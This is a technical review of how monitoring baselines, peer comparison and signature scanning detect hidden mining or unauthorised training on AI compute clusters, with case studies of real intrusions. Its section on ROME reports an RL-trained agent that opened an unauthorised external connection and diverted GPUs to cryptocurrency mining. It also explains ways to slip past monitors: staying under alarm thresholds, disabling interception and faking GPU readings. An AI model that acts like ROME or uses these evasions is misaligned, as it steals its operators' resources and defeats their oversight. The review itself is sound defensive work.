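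*Detecting Anomalies in Systems for AI Using Hardware Telemetry* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, October 2025) argues that preset thresholds and labelled examples do not suit cloud providers. A provider cannot see which programs its customers run, and customers start, enlarge and stop jobs whenever they like. Behaviour that is normal for one job on one type of machine may be abnormal elsewhere. A revised version from 2026 says more directly that cloud hardware is too varied for one healthy baseline.

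When the team tested Prodigy on its own GPU machines, more than half of the error values on healthy runs exceeded the alarm threshold. Prodigy also failed to detect GPUs with restricted power, even when the team trained it on healthy runs. The test was hard on Prodigy, because Prodigy does not measure GPUs and the team was comparing it with a competing system of its own. But a provider that moved a baseline to new hardware would face the same difficulty. The difficulty matters less on a cluster with one type of GPU and a short list of jobs, where an operator could record each job on the hardware that will run it.

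### Comparing machines within one job

The machines in a large training job do nearly identical work, so an operator can compare them with one another at the same moment instead of using a general baseline. ByteDance does this with a system that Deng, Shi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Minder*. Normal readings differ between jobs, and they give the example of a GPU at 70°C, which is abnormal at a clock speed of 1,350 MHz but normal in a job that runs its GPUs at 1,800 MHz.

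Minder examines one measurement at a time, starting with those that best indicate faults:

1. An autoencoder smooths a few seconds of readings from each machine.
2. The software adds up the distances between each machine's result and all the others.
3. The machine with the largest total becomes a suspect if its normalised score exceeds a threshold.
4. If the same machine remains the suspect for four minutes, Minder raises an alarm. The cluster then replaces the machine and restarts the job from a checkpoint.

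Suppose four machines have readings of 10, 10, 10 and 20. Their total distances from the other three machines are 10, 10, 10 and 30, so the last machine stands out. If all four have readings of 20, every total is zero, so none stands out.

The team tested Minder on 150 faults that engineers had confirmed, collected over nine months from jobs with four to more than 1,500 machines. They used the first three months for training and the rest for testing. Precision was 90.4% and recall 88.3%, compared with 78.8% and 76.7% when they used the Mahalanobis distance. The true precision is probably lower, because ByteDance replaces suspect machines so quickly that engineers often cannot confirm whether they were faulty, and the test left out these unconfirmed cases.

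Network measurements are essential to Minder, but some identify faults better than others. In one incident, a slow connection inside one machine slowed a 128-machine job for 40 minutes. Network throughput fell from 6.5 to 4.9 gigabits per second on every machine, so it did little to identify the cause. But the faulty machine sent far more requests for other equipment to pause transmission. In ByteDance's records, the number of pause requests was abnormal in every fault of this type, while throughput was abnormal in only a third.

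Minder has more trouble when many machines fail together. In ByteDance's example, a network switch restart disconnects 32 of 600 machines, and the effects spread to the others within milliseconds. Minder takes only one reading a second, so it can hardly distinguish the disconnected machines from the rest. Such events make up less than 1% of faults at ByteDance.

For security, peer comparison works best against an intruder who takes over one machine in a large job. A miner there would probably change that machine's load and leave the others waiting for it. But if a user submits an unapproved model, every machine trains it and their readings match. The same is true if the user increases the batch size or spreads hidden work evenly across the job. Chen and colleagues describe an equivalent problem with faults. If a whole group of machines is misconfigured from the start, there are no healthy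 peers or earlier healthy readings to compare them with.

Peer comparison also depends on the machines having similar work. Each job that Minder monitors uses one type of GPU and network card and divides the work evenly. *GUARD* (2026), a presentation on another peer-based system, warns that imbalances are harder to detect in models that use expert parallelism, because the work and traffic on each machine keep changing.

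### Comparing a job with its own past

A job's earlier behaviour can serve as the baseline instead. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *GREYHOUND* to find slowdowns on a shared cluster with more than 10,000 GPUs. They argue that GPU utilisation is a poor way to locate a slow component because the other GPUs wait for it, so utilisation falls on all of them at once.

Greyhound estimates the length of training steps by intercepting calls to the communication library NCCL. It finds the repeating sequence of calls and measures the time between one call and its counterpart in the next repetition. In tests with different ways of splitting the work, the estimates were within 1.2% of the true step length. Greyhound then uses a change-point method to detect lasting changes in step length and discards any change of less than 10%.

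The team submitted small training jobs across the cluster and had people label the slowdowns. Change-point detection alone had a false-positive rate of 18% on single-machine jobs and 34% on four-machine jobs. With the 10% check added, Greyhound raised no false alarms in either group, and it missed one of 44 slowdowns in the four-machine group and none in the single-machine group. The healthy sample was small, with 386 single-machine cases and 64 four-machine cases, so the true false-positive rates could still be as high as about 0.8% and 4.6%.

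After detecting a slowdown, Greyhound uses peer comparison to locate it. The software times groups of GPUs that exchange equal amounts of data and flags any group more than 10% slower than the median. It then pauses the job for a few seconds to test the GPUs and links in the flagged groups. In a trial on 256 GPUs, it found all 12 slowdowns that the researchers had introduced, after an average of 10.6 seconds.

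The check that removes false alarms can also let hidden work go undetected. If a user adds work that lengthens each step by 9%, that work gets 0.09/1.09, or about 8%, of the job's GPU time. On a job with 1,024 GPUs, that equals the full-time use of about 85. A user could also add the work in stages, since the slowdown that Greyhound missed was a series of changes each smaller than 10%. Greyhound intercepts NCCL calls through a Linux setting that applies to the user's own program, so a user might be able to disable it.

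*eACGM* (Xu, Xie and Chen, 2025) compared a wider range of measurements with recent activity, such as the previous hour. Its detector records Python, PyTorch and GPU software events, NVML readings, and the duration and size of NCCL messages. It fits a Gaussian mixture model, which represents normal behaviour as several overlapping clouds of points, and flags anything far from all of them. The researchers tested it on two six-GPU machines by introducing faults during the training of a language model.

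| Fault | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Network delays and lost data | 85.0% | 80.1% |
| Delays in PyTorch, Python or GPU software | 73.8–76.5% | 73.9–78.2% |
| Abnormal GPU hardware readings | 65.1% | 59.5% |

The hardware test is the most relevant to misuse because the researchers created the anomalies by making several processes share a GPU, as a hidden training job might. The detector missed about 40% of these anomalies, and its accuracy and recall imply it wrongly flagged roughly a third of normal samples. About five-sixths of the full dataset was normal. If the hardware test had the same proportion, a detector that never raised an alarm would have been 83% accurate.

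Kimpson's current probe detected shared GPUs far more reliably, but it took many more readings and its baseline was fitted to one small model. The eACGM result gives reason to doubt that ordinary GPU readings and a general model of recent activity would perform as well.

eACGM performed best on communication faults, but it needs access to the software inside the job. When Chen and colleagues ran it from outside the customer's virtual machine, where a cloud provider would have to run it, it could not record NCCL or PyTorch events and missed all four faults they tested. Their own system, called Unveil in the revised paper, uses measurements available outside the virtual machine, including network throughput and retransmissions. It compares each three-second window with all earlier windows in the same run.

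Unveil's baseline begins with the first five overlapping windows, or about seven seconds of activity. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline, like any taken from a job's own start, may miss an anomaly that is present from the beginning and stays completely stable. Refitting to the last hour does not help, because hidden training that continues for more than an hour becomes part of the baseline.

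### When the readings disappear

Some failing GPUs give normal readings until the readings disappear. Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel (2026), in *When GPUs Fail Quietly*, studied this at GWDG, a computing centre in Göttingen. They identified seven incidents in which a machine lost contact with a GPU, and had complete records for five. Temperature, power and utilisation gave little or no consistent warning. In all five cases, some or all of the GPU readings then disappeared. In one case, they disappeared many hours before the centre's routine health check found the fault.

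The timing is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers dated each failure from when the monitoring system began to receive far fewer readings, so the failure and the loss of data were bound to coincide. The records also had only one reading every ten minutes, which could hide a brief warning.

The team then tested whether an isolation forest could give earlier warnings if it also received data on the condition of the monitoring system, such as how long each round of data collection took and how many readings it returned. With alarms limited to 1% of windows, the average warning time increased from 20 to 70 minutes, and the median from zero to 15. However, these warnings preceded periods of unusual temperature change, which the researchers used as a substitute for labelled failures, so the result does not show that the forest could predict the loss of a GPU.

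Missing readings matter for security because an intruder who turns off the monitor could leave the same gap as a fault. Detectors often fill such gaps before scoring the data. Minder, for example, uses the nearest available reading. A security monitor should instead record the gap as an event. If an external power meter showed that the machine was still working hard during the gap, a simple GPU failure would be a less likely explanation.

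### Changing machines and retraining

The machines in a long training job change often. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites Meta's figure of one hardware failure every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs. After a failure, the job may resume on different machines and split the work differently. A baseline for each machine would then be out of date, even though the user is still training the same approved model.

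Aksar and colleagues chose one model for all machines partly because it is hard to maintain a separate model for each of thousands of machines. But a single model has to treat every machine's usual variation as normal, including that of machines that have always been slow. Such machines can escape notice. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training on 504 GPUs where the operators did not record the speed of individual steps, so they found slow machines only by comparing one training session with another.

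Peer comparison adapts to such changes because the other machines provide a new reference every second. Minder's autoencoder could still become outdated, but the test suggests that this happens slowly, since after training on three months of data it worked well on faults from the next six. Deng and colleagues report a single result for those six months, which could hide a gradual decline in performance.

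Frequent retraining has its own risks. Chen and colleagues warn that a model refitted to recent data can learn misleading patterns during long jobs. Automatic retraining may also teach the detector to accept misuse, as Kimpson's contamination tests showed. It would be safer to retrain only after a documented change to the hardware, software or approved work, and to supervise the new recordings.

### Ordinary events that look like unapproved work

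Slowdowns are probably the most common source of confusion. Wu and colleagues found that 16 of the 27 jobs they examined, all using at least 512 GPUs, slowed down at some point. The slow periods lasted 72 minutes on average, and one job fell to 10% of its normal speed. Network congestion contributed to all 16 cases. Lin and colleagues, cited in *From Detection to Recovery*, found slow workers in 42.5% of jobs on another set of training clusters. The main causes there were in the jobs themselves, such as unevenly divided layers and pauses while Python cleared unused memory.

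A monitor that treated every change in step length as a departure from the approved configuration would therefore raise alarms on about half of large jobs. The table lists other ordinary events that could cause alarms, with records that might explain them.

| Event | What could look unapproved | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Slow machine or congested link | Longer steps and lower power across the job | Network counters and hardware tests |
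| Restart after a fault | New processes, different machines, another way of splitting the work | Scheduler and fault logs |
| Automatic repair | Uneven shares of the batch, changed traffic between machines | Repair software's log |
| Software or driver update | New programs, altered step length or power readings | Record of approved changes |
| Lost GPU or failed monitor | Missing readings | Health check and external power meter |
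| New approved model | Different step length, memory use and traffic | Updated approved configuration |

Automatic repairs can be especially confusing because they change how a job runs without any action by the user. Greyhound can give a slow GPU group less of the batch while keeping the total batch size the same. It can also move heavy traffic away from a congested link by swapping the roles of two machines, a swap that takes about a minute. Either change could look like a user altering how the work is split.

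A log can explain an alarm only if the log has enough detail to match the particular change and the suspect could not alter it. For example, a restart may explain why a job moved to new machines, but not why its gradient traffic doubled.

Unlike the other events, a new model changes the work itself. Step length, memory use and traffic would change in the same way whether or not anyone had approved the model, so a monitor can tell an approved model from an unapproved one only by checking for the approval.

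## Reported cases of misuse and what revealed them

Most reported misuse of AI computing has been cryptocurrency mining. These cases come from working systems, so they can show what alerted people in practice. However, published accounts rarely include the telemetry needed to test a baseline.

The table covers the main recent cases. The entries for what ran, how long it ran and what raised the first alarm come from published accounts unless marked as inferred. The last two columns are inferred entirely from how each intrusion worked. The cases repeatedly involve Ray, which spreads Python programs across many machines, and AI gateways, which pass requests from a company's applications to AI models.

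| Case | What ran | How long | First alarm | Could a compute baseline have caught it? | Could a process baseline have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowRay 2.0, Ray clusters, 2025 | Processor and GPU miners | Two waves, before and after early November | Unclear | Probably, on lightly used machines | Probably |
| ROME, an AI agent in training, reported 2025 | Mining and an unauthorised outside connection | On and off over several training runs | Firewall alerts | Possibly | Only if it covered network connections |
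| AI gateway, June 2026 | Mining, judging by its activity | Seen on 12 June, total unclear | A monitoring service (inferred) | Very probably | Probably |
| Kestra workflow server, reported August 2026 | A miner (inferred) | Unclear | Unclear | Probably | Probably |
| Breached clouds, reported September 2026 | An open-weight AI model (suspected) | Unclear | Unclear | Only if the victim did little similar work | Possibly |
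| SANSAR, Ray cluster, October 2026 | Processor and GPU miners | Seen in late October, total unclear | Unclear | Not from the falsified utilisation alone | Probably, before it hid its processes |

### Supercomputers and Ray clusters

In May 2020 several European supercomputing centres, including the operators of Britain's ARCHER, shut out their users after intruders logged in with stolen credentials. The security team at EGI, a federation of computing centres, linked one group of intrusions to cryptocurrency mining but could not establish the purpose of another. At least one mining program ran only at night. Supercomputers run queued jobs all night, so looking for busy machines to which the scheduler had assigned no job would have been more useful than comparing activity with a separate baseline for each hour of the day.

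Ray clusters were easier to break into. By default, Ray's job service runs submitted code without requiring a password, so anyone can submit a job if the owner leaves the service open to the internet. Such a break-in looks much like normal use. In 2024, researchers reported ShadowRay, a first mining campaign against these exposed clusters.

In the second campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, the malware spread by itself from one exposed cluster to the next. Oligo Security found that the attackers held processor use to about 60% to avoid detection. That level would not trigger an alarm set at 90%, but the miner would stand out against the baseline of a machine that usually ran at 20%. It would be harder to detect on a training machine whose processors were already busy loading data.

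The attackers also hid their GPU use from Ray's monitoring. This would not by itself change the readings from NVML or a power meter, so an operator could have found the discrepancy by comparing either with Ray's figures.

Wiz, another security company, reports that the hijacked machines fetched updated scripts every 15 minutes. A process baseline fitted before the intrusion should have flagged these downloads, but they might have been included as normal activity in one fitted afterwards. GitLab, which hosted the scripts, banned the attackers' accounts in early November 2025, but the attackers moved to GitHub and continued the campaign.

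Some victims may have been able to notice the misuse without a statistical model. Several criminal groups were competing for the same processors, and Oligo found that they often stopped legitimate work to make room for their miners. A researcher whose job had stopped without explanation would have had good reason to investigate.

### Falsified GPU readings

The SANSAR operation of October 2026 interfered with GPU readings. Elastic Security Labs, the research group of the software company Elastic, discovered the operation, and Salim Bitam described it in the group's November report. According to The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026), the intruders entered through an exposed Ray job agent. They ran jobs to list the available GPUs, then submitted another that connected to their own computer and gave them a command line.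 After gaining administrator rights, they hid selected processes and files and installed an altered NVML library.

Monitoring tools that used this library received a GPU utilisation of 0%, with random temperatures of 36–46°C and random power readings of 100–200 W. A baseline that used only utilisation would have classified the GPU as idle. But the 0% reading would contradict the scheduler's log if the log showed a training job on that machine. Power and temperature normally rise and fall together, so a baseline that included their correlation might also have flagged the random values.

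An external power meter would provide a stronger check. If a machine has eight GPUs that each draw 600 W while mining, the altered library would report a total of 0.8–1.6 kW, while the meter would record at least 4.8 kW. The difference of more than 3 kW is far too large to be ordinary measurement error. The comparison works only if the operator keeps the meter's readings where an intruder who controls the machine cannot change them.

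The best chance of detecting the intruders with a process baseline would have been before they gained administrator rights. Ray jobs normally start Python programs, and engineers often list a machine's GPUs, so neither step is very suspicious. Jobs less often open a command line for somebody outside the cluster, and it is rarer still for the account to acquire a new login key soon afterwards. The intruders later built a kernel module, an addition to the core of the operating system. Driver updates can also build kernel modules, so an investigator would need to check the time of the build against the record of approved changes.

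Once the malware was hiding processes, a monitor on the same machine might have missed the miners. Log entries copied to another server before then would still have shown how the intruders got in. It is unclear what alerted Elastic's researchers, so the case doesn't show whether any of these methods worked in practice.

### A firewall alert during training

*Let It Flow* (2025) gives the clearest account of a first alarm, from an incident in which nobody had broken in. It describes ROME, a model that its developers trained with reinforcement learning to carry out tasks by running commands and using software tools. The commands ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them away from other systems.

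Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from servers that were training an AI model. The alerts included attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker. But the violations returned at irregular intervals in several training runs, so the team compared the alert times with system telemetry and training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the model was running code, and the model's logs contained the commands that had led to it.

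The team found that ROME had opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let someone control the machine remotely. It had also diverted GPUs from training to cryptocurrency mining. Neither action was part of its task. The matching logs are good evidence that the model's commands caused the traffic, but much weaker evidence of why it issued them. The developers describe the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning but report no experiment that isolates the cause. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought the incident to a wider audience, but its account relies on the same paper.

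The developers stress that the first warning came from security monitoring rather than "training curves". Such curves usually track how well a model is learning and could stay normal while something else used spare GPU time, so the remark does not show that a compute baseline would have failed. The team used system telemetry to investigate the alerts, but does not describe any baseline that was already scoring that telemetry.

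The account doesn't say how much GPU time the mining took or when it ran, so it is unclear whether a baseline would have detected it. Reinforcement learning produces an uneven load because some attempts take much longer than others, so mining during the gaps could look like ordinary variation. Sustained mining on one GPU would be easier to detect by comparing that GPU with others doing the same work. If the sandbox had no legitimate need for a GPU, any GPU use by its programs would be suspicious without further analysis.

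The commands would have been hard to detect with a process baseline because coding agents run unfamiliar programs as part of their normal work. A rule that training sandboxes may contact only a short list of addresses would have caught the outside connection, and probably the mining traffic, without anyone having to decide which commands were normal.

### AI gateways and breached clouds

A compute baseline works better on an AI gateway, which mainly forwards requests and needs little processing power of its own when the models run on other machines. Darktrace, a British security company, recorded activity consistent with cryptocurrency mining on one such machine on 12 June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The machine ran LiteLLM, a common gateway program, and had permission to use AI models hosted by Amazon. A miner would probably have made the machine's processors far busier than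 usual.

If the intruder also took credentials, that alarm would have revealed only part of the problem. Darktrace found suspicious activity involving cloud accounts the next day, but SecurityBuzz's *Cryptomining on AI Gateway Shows Cloud Risks Moving Into AI Stack* reports that the company could not confirm a link between the two events.

Microsoft described more intrusions that August in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), which covers attacks on exposed AI systems that included credential theft and cryptocurrency mining. In one case, Microsoft judged that the intruders had probably entered through Kestra, a program that runs automated workflows. They searched for secrets, collected data and then quickly used the computing power to make money, probably by mining. An unexpected miner would be fairly easy to find on a server that ran a few regular workflows,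 but harder to find on one that handled large and varied jobs.

Another of Microsoft's cases, on a LiteLLM gateway, began with a search for API keys, passwords and database details. Cyber Security News reports that the first malicious program read these from the settings of the gateway's main process and sent them out. Such a search takes very little computing power, so a compute baseline would almost certainly miss it. A record of program starts might have revealed the unfamiliar program, and network records might have shown where it sent the data.

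In a separate post on AI systems, Microsoft argues that the problem is less the detection technology than what security teams have come to accept. It says AI workloads have "normalized behaviors that are red flags in every other context". If engineers routinely download and run unchecked model files, a process baseline fitted to the cluster's existing activity will classify such downloads as normal, including those that contain hidden code.

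Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a case from September 2026 that involved no mining. Google suspects a group called UNC6508 of running open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, in cloud systems it had broken into. The group has allegedly been linked to China and to a long campaign against research institutions. SiliconANGLE also calls the activity "suspected", whereas International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026) presents it as established.

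Using a victim's machines saves money and keeps the group's prompts away from AI companies that monitor their own services for misuse. It also means that the victim or its cloud provider is best placed to notice. If the victim had never used GPUs, the first one would be obvious on the bill. On a busy cluster that already served AI models, extra inference might look like a rise in customer demand. A classifier that distinguishes training from inference would correctly label the work as inference and raise no alarm. A declared-work baseline might detect the unfamiliar model, though Kimpson did not test replacing one approved language model with another.

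SiliconANGLE also reports a simpler theft in April, in which an attacker used an exposed access token to start powerful GPU machines at the victim's expense. A spending limit or required approval for new GPU machines could have stopped this before there was any telemetry to score.

Some attacks are too quick for a daily review of alarms. International Business Times describes a campaign in which attackers used AI agents from a compromised cloud system to collect more than 23,800 secrets, including API keys. The campaign took less than six hours to plan, build and carry out. Its network scanning would probably have been a better warning than its computing load.

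### No unauthorised training run among these cases

None of these cases is a documented unauthorised training run. ROME's training was approved, and the mining took GPUs away from it. UNC6508 apparently ran already trained models. The April case comes closest, because the attacker started GPU machines that could have been used for training, and it is unclear what ran on them.

Mining would probably make up most of the known cases even if hidden training also occurs. Scanners can recognise common mining programs, and miners usually contact a pool, whereas training needs no outside contact once the data and software are in place. An employee who trained an unapproved model might break only an internal rule, and the employer would have little reason to publicise the incident.

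But hidden training may also be less common than hidden mining. A miner can earn money from one hijacked machine, even if they lose access the next day. Training a large model requires many well-connected GPUs for a long time, which is difficult for an intruder whose hijacked machines are scattered across companies. Fine-tuning a small model is much easier and could be done on one machine.

These incidents therefore provide no detection rate for hidden training. Some of the lessons still apply, because falsified NVML readings could conceal training as easily as mining. Others may not, because a training run that stayed inside the cluster would not produce the mining traffic that helped to expose ROME.

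### Which cases become public

Public reports include only intrusions that somebody discovered and chose to disclose. Suppose there are 100 intrusions, 50 by careless cryptocurrency miners and 50 by careful intruders who hide well. If operators discover 80% of the first group and 4% of the second, they find 40 careless miners and two careful intruders. Careless miners would then make up 95% of known cases but only half of all intrusions. Judging a detector by the known cases would greatly overstate how well it works against careful intruders.

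*Crypto-Hotwire* (2021) describes illegal cryptocurrency mining at a university, which produced about seven alerts a day between 17 January and 28 February 2018. One user had left mining-pool passwords on the computer, along with a browser history that led investigators to the pools and allowed them to establish when each mining session had started and ended. The researchers believed that mining would have been much harder to detect if it had communicated less with the rest of the network. After the university introduced countermeasures in February, mining became harder to identify, and alerts alone could not show whether people had stopped or were hiding it better.

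Many of these reports come from security companies, which mainly observe internet-exposed systems and their own customers, and which have a commercial interest in detection. Microsoft's website lists Gund and Maniath's account under "Detection and protection success stories". The account may still be accurate, but that category is unlikely to include a customer whose monitor missed the same attack.

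Other reports start from the malware and may never identify what first alerted a victim. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) analyses a script used to hijack servers that run ComfyUI, an image-generation program. One version disguised part of itself as a GPU performance monitor and downloaded the malware again every six hours. These details can help operators look for infections, but they do not show how many operators noticed one by themselves or how long that took.

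False alarms are even less likely to become public. The ROME developers reported the firewall alerts because the investigation found something remarkable. If the firewall had also raised ten similar bursts of alerts that month over harmless software updates, the developers would have had little reason to mention them in the paper. Without a count of false alarms, nobody can calculate the precision of the firewall's alerts.

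Operators could collect better evidence by recording the outcome of every alarm, including those with innocent explanations. They could then calculate the precision and, with a count of legitimate jobs, the false-positive rate. They would have to measure the detection rate with harmless imitations of misuse, such as the test runs that Kimpson recommends.

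## Baselines compared with signature scanning

Most of the reported incidents involved cryptocurrency mining. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) reports that the program XMRig accounts for the vast majority of mining on hijacked GPUs. A scanner that recognises XMRig can therefore catch many intruders without any record of the cluster's normal work. But it needs a known pattern to match, and an unapproved training run may not contain one.

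### How a scanner recognises a program

The simplest signature is an exact hash, a short code computed from the whole contents of a file. The scanner compares each file's hash with a list of hashes from known malware. Two different files almost never have the same hash, so false alarms are very rare. But changing a single bit of a cryptocurrency miner changes its hash, so the scanner misses the altered file.

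Byte patterns tolerate more change. Analysts usually write them in YARA, a language whose rules list pieces of text or code and specify how many must be present. A rule for a miner might list the usual prefix of mining-pool addresses, the names of some settings and a few constants from the mining algorithm, and require any two of them. Software can also write the rules. AutoYara, for example, builds them from byte sequences that are common in one malware family and rare in harmless programs.

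Malware can compress or encrypt itself on disk, but normally has to unpack itself in memory to run. Google's Virtual Machine Threat Detection therefore reads the memory of rented virtual machines from the hypervisor, the software that runs them, where an intruder inside the virtual machine cannot easily interfere. According to Google Cloud, it scans each machine every 30 minutes. It compares hashes of memory pages with those of known miners, and uses YARA rules to find constants that mining algorithms need. It also checks how much processor time each program uses and the processor's hardware performance counters, so it is not purely a signature scanner. The documentation does not mention scanning GPU memory.

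A scan every half hour can miss short runs. A miner that runs for ten minutes at a random time has about a one-in-three chance of being in memory during a scan.

Scanners can also compare network traffic with lists of known mining pools and other suspicious addresses. An intruder can evade these lists by sending traffic through a new address. *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) argues that network detection is easier to evade than detection of the mining algorithm. Miners can fairly easily change how they communicate with a pool, but changing the algorithm requires changing the currency's own rules.

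### Fuzzy hashes of scientific programs

A fuzzy hash changes only slightly when a file changes slightly. SSDeep, a common method, cuts a file into pieces at points that depend on its contents, hashes each piece and joins the results into one string. If someone inserts a few bytes near the start, most of the later cuts still fall at the same points in the contents, so most of the string stays the same. To compare two files, SSDeep counts the edits needed to turn one string into the other and converts the count into a similarity score from 0 to 100.

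*Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification* (Jakobsche and Ciorba, 2024) tests fuzzy hashing on 5,333 executable files from 92 scientific programs at the University of Basel. The method hashes each whole file, the readable text inside it, and the names of its functions and variables. A random forest then uses the similarities between hashes to identify the program, or labels the file "unknown" if no match is strong enough. The average F-score across programs was 90%.

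Unlike most of the laboratory studies of telemetry, this one included programs absent from the training data. The forest labelled 75% of files from the 19 omitted programs as unknown and misclassified the rest as programs in the training data. Omitted programs accounted for 92% of all the files it labelled unknown. These figures imply that it also labelled about 3% of files from familiar programs as unknown. One omitted program, AUGUSTUS, was another installation of a program in the training data, but that accounts for at most 14 of about 213 misses.

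The files came from the computing centre's own software collection and included no malware. Function and variable names accounted for 79% of the forest's total feature importance. A user can remove these names with a standard tool, and the researchers left out files without them. The method also cannot distinguish between Python scripts, because the executable is always the Python interpreter, so it is nearly useless for telling one PyTorch job from another.

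A later system, *SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025), addresses part of this problem. It loads a small library into each program as it starts. For Python jobs, it records a fuzzy hash of the script and identifies which packages the script imported. SIREN collected data from 13,448 jobs run by 12 volunteers on LUMI, a European supercomputer.

In one case, SIREN identified a program with an uninformative name as icon, a climate and weather code. One known copy matched perfectly. Comparing whole files gave several other copies a similarity of zero, but comparing function names gave them 82, so the choice of what to hash strongly affects the result.

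SIREN does not yet cover programs inside containers, which many AI training jobs use. It also relies on a Linux setting that a user could probably change to avoid being recorded.

### The dispute over hardware performance counters

Hardware performance counters seemed to offer a way to recognise malware even after its author had rewritten the code, because a program that does the same job should use memory and the processor in much the same way. *On the Feasibility of Online Malware Detection with Performance Counters* (Demme, Maycock and colleagues, 2013) tested this on 503 malicious and 210 harmless programs, mostly for Android phones. One malware family had 187 variants, each of which would need its own exact hash. After training on a third of them, the detector flagged 96.6% of the threads (separately running parts of a program) from the remaining variants, with a false-positive rate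 of at most 10%.

Results for other families ranged from 25% to 100%. Detection was weaker for rootkits, which hide an intruder by altering how other programs behave. About half of the families had only one variant, so for these the team tested whether the detector could recognise another run of the same program. The training labels were also crude, because the team labelled all of an infected app's activity as malware even though much of it could be harmless.

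In *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware: Myth or Fact?* (2018), Zhou, Gupta and colleagues saw no reason why low-level hardware counts should reveal whether a program is malicious. Ransomware and a legitimate security program, for example, may both encrypt files, and the difference is who holds the key. They also criticised earlier studies for testing detectors on programs from the training data, since a simple hash could identify any program known in advance.

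The team recorded 962 harmless and 962 malicious programs on Windows computers. In one test, the F-score of a random forest fell from 84.8% to 81.3% when the test programs were absent from the training data, and that of a neural network fell from 78.8% to 35.7%. But when the researchers repeated the tests with 1,000 random divisions of the data, the average F-score barely changed, going from 83.8% to 83.6% for the forest and from 74.0% to 73.7% for the neural network. The results are therefore only weak evidence that unfamiliar programs are harder to classify, though they are good evidence that these detectors perform poorly on familiar and unfamiliar programs alike.

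If the test had equal numbers of harmless and malicious recordings, the forest's precision and recall imply false alarms on about 15% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a detector would flag about 200 of the 1,323 programs on a new Windows 7 computer, which is far too many. Zhou and colleagues calculate 264 for a detector with 80% precision, but they confuse the share of alarms that are false with the share of harmless programs that cause alarms.

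The researchers also added ransomware to the text editor Notepad++. Five of their six detectors missed it completely, and about half of the sixth's alarms came from the unmodified editor. The ransomware encrypted one file every five seconds, so the editor's normal activity hid its effect on the counters.

A year later, *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security*, by Das, Werner and colleagues, examined how reliable the measurements were. Repeated runs of one program can give different counts, partly because the operating system interrupts it and other programs share the processor. Only 10% of the 41 security papers the team reviewed acknowledged this problem. When the team separated each program's counts properly, the average F-score for telling malware from harmless programs rose from 87% to 89%. The detectors still confused Internet Explorer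 with malware too often for practical use. The team concluded that the counters were "too fragile" to be the only source of data for such detectors.

*A Cautionary Tale about Detecting Malware Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2021), by Zhou's team, again concluded that counter readings and machine learning cannot reliably distinguish malware from harmless programs. *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 kinds of classifier on equal numbers of malicious and harmless samples. A neural network was 82.3% accurate with 16 counters and 76.6% accurate with two. Using two counters is more realistic because processors can record only a few events at once. Other researchers have studied related problems, such as hardware faults that affect the detectors (*Silent Blindness*, 2026).

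Most of these detectors are classifiers, which share a weakness with signature scanning. *Anomaly Detection for malware identification using Hardware Performance Counters* (2015) notes that a classifier trained on known malware may have trouble with new malware, much as antivirus software does. A declared-work baseline aims only to detect undeclared work, malicious or not. The objection that counters cannot reveal intent is therefore less damaging to Kimpson's method, but the objection about unstable measurements still applies.

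### Comparisons on the same data

The fairest comparison would be to run a scanner and a baseline on the same machines at the same time. Demme and colleagues did not run a scanner on their data because they believed scanners could not detect new variants. That assumption may be too strong, since a good YARA rule can match variants that share some code.

Malware collections can also bias the comparison the other way, in favour of the signature scanner. Das and colleagues used samples that first appeared between 2006 and 2011, and sorted them into families using labels derived from antivirus products. Those products must already have recognised the samples, so an up-to-date scanner would have had an easy test. It would be fairer to stop updating the scanner on a certain date and test it only on malware that appeared later.

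Guerra and colleagues' study of process records comes closer to a direct comparison, because they tested an allowlist of familiar program names against trained detectors on the same data. But an allowlist lists permitted software, so their result is weak evidence about scanners that look for forbidden software.

There is even less evidence on GPUs. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* compared three XMRig configurations with two graphics programs and a video game on one gaming card. The miners were ordinary public programs that an exact hash could have identified, and none of the legitimate programs trained a model. None of these studies compared a scanner with a baseline on a GPU cluster, so predictions for clusters must rest mainly on how the methods work.

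### Five cases

The table gives the expected result for each method in five cases. These are inferences from how each method works and the evidence on it, not measured detection rates.

| Case | Signature scanning | Compute baseline | Process or network baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known miner | Very likely to detect it | Likely on an idle machine, less so on a busy one | Likely |
| Recompiled miner | Exact hashes fail, but other patterns may match | Same as for the known miner | Likely |
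| Unauthorised fine-tuning with approved software | Nothing to match | Likely if the job differs from its approved configuration | Unlikely |
| Approved job on forbidden data | Only if it finds an unchanged copy of a listed file | Very unlikely | Only with records of the files opened |
| Slow theft of files | Only if the intruder uses a known tool or address | Almost none | Possible if the intruder uses a new program or address |

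Signature scanning is the better method for detecting a known miner. It works even if the miner runs slowly, and the alert includes the program's name. With a baseline, the same miner might look like a small, harmless change in the approved work.

Recompiling the miner defeats exact hashes but may leave other patterns in place. *A Survey of Binary Code Similarity* (2019) reports that the data stored in a program stay the same under different compiler optimisation settings, which seems to be a key reason why fuzzy hashes of whole files still work. The constants in the mining algorithm may survive too, although a careful author could make the miner calculate them only when needed. Recompiling should hardly affect the compute baseline, because the new version does the same work.

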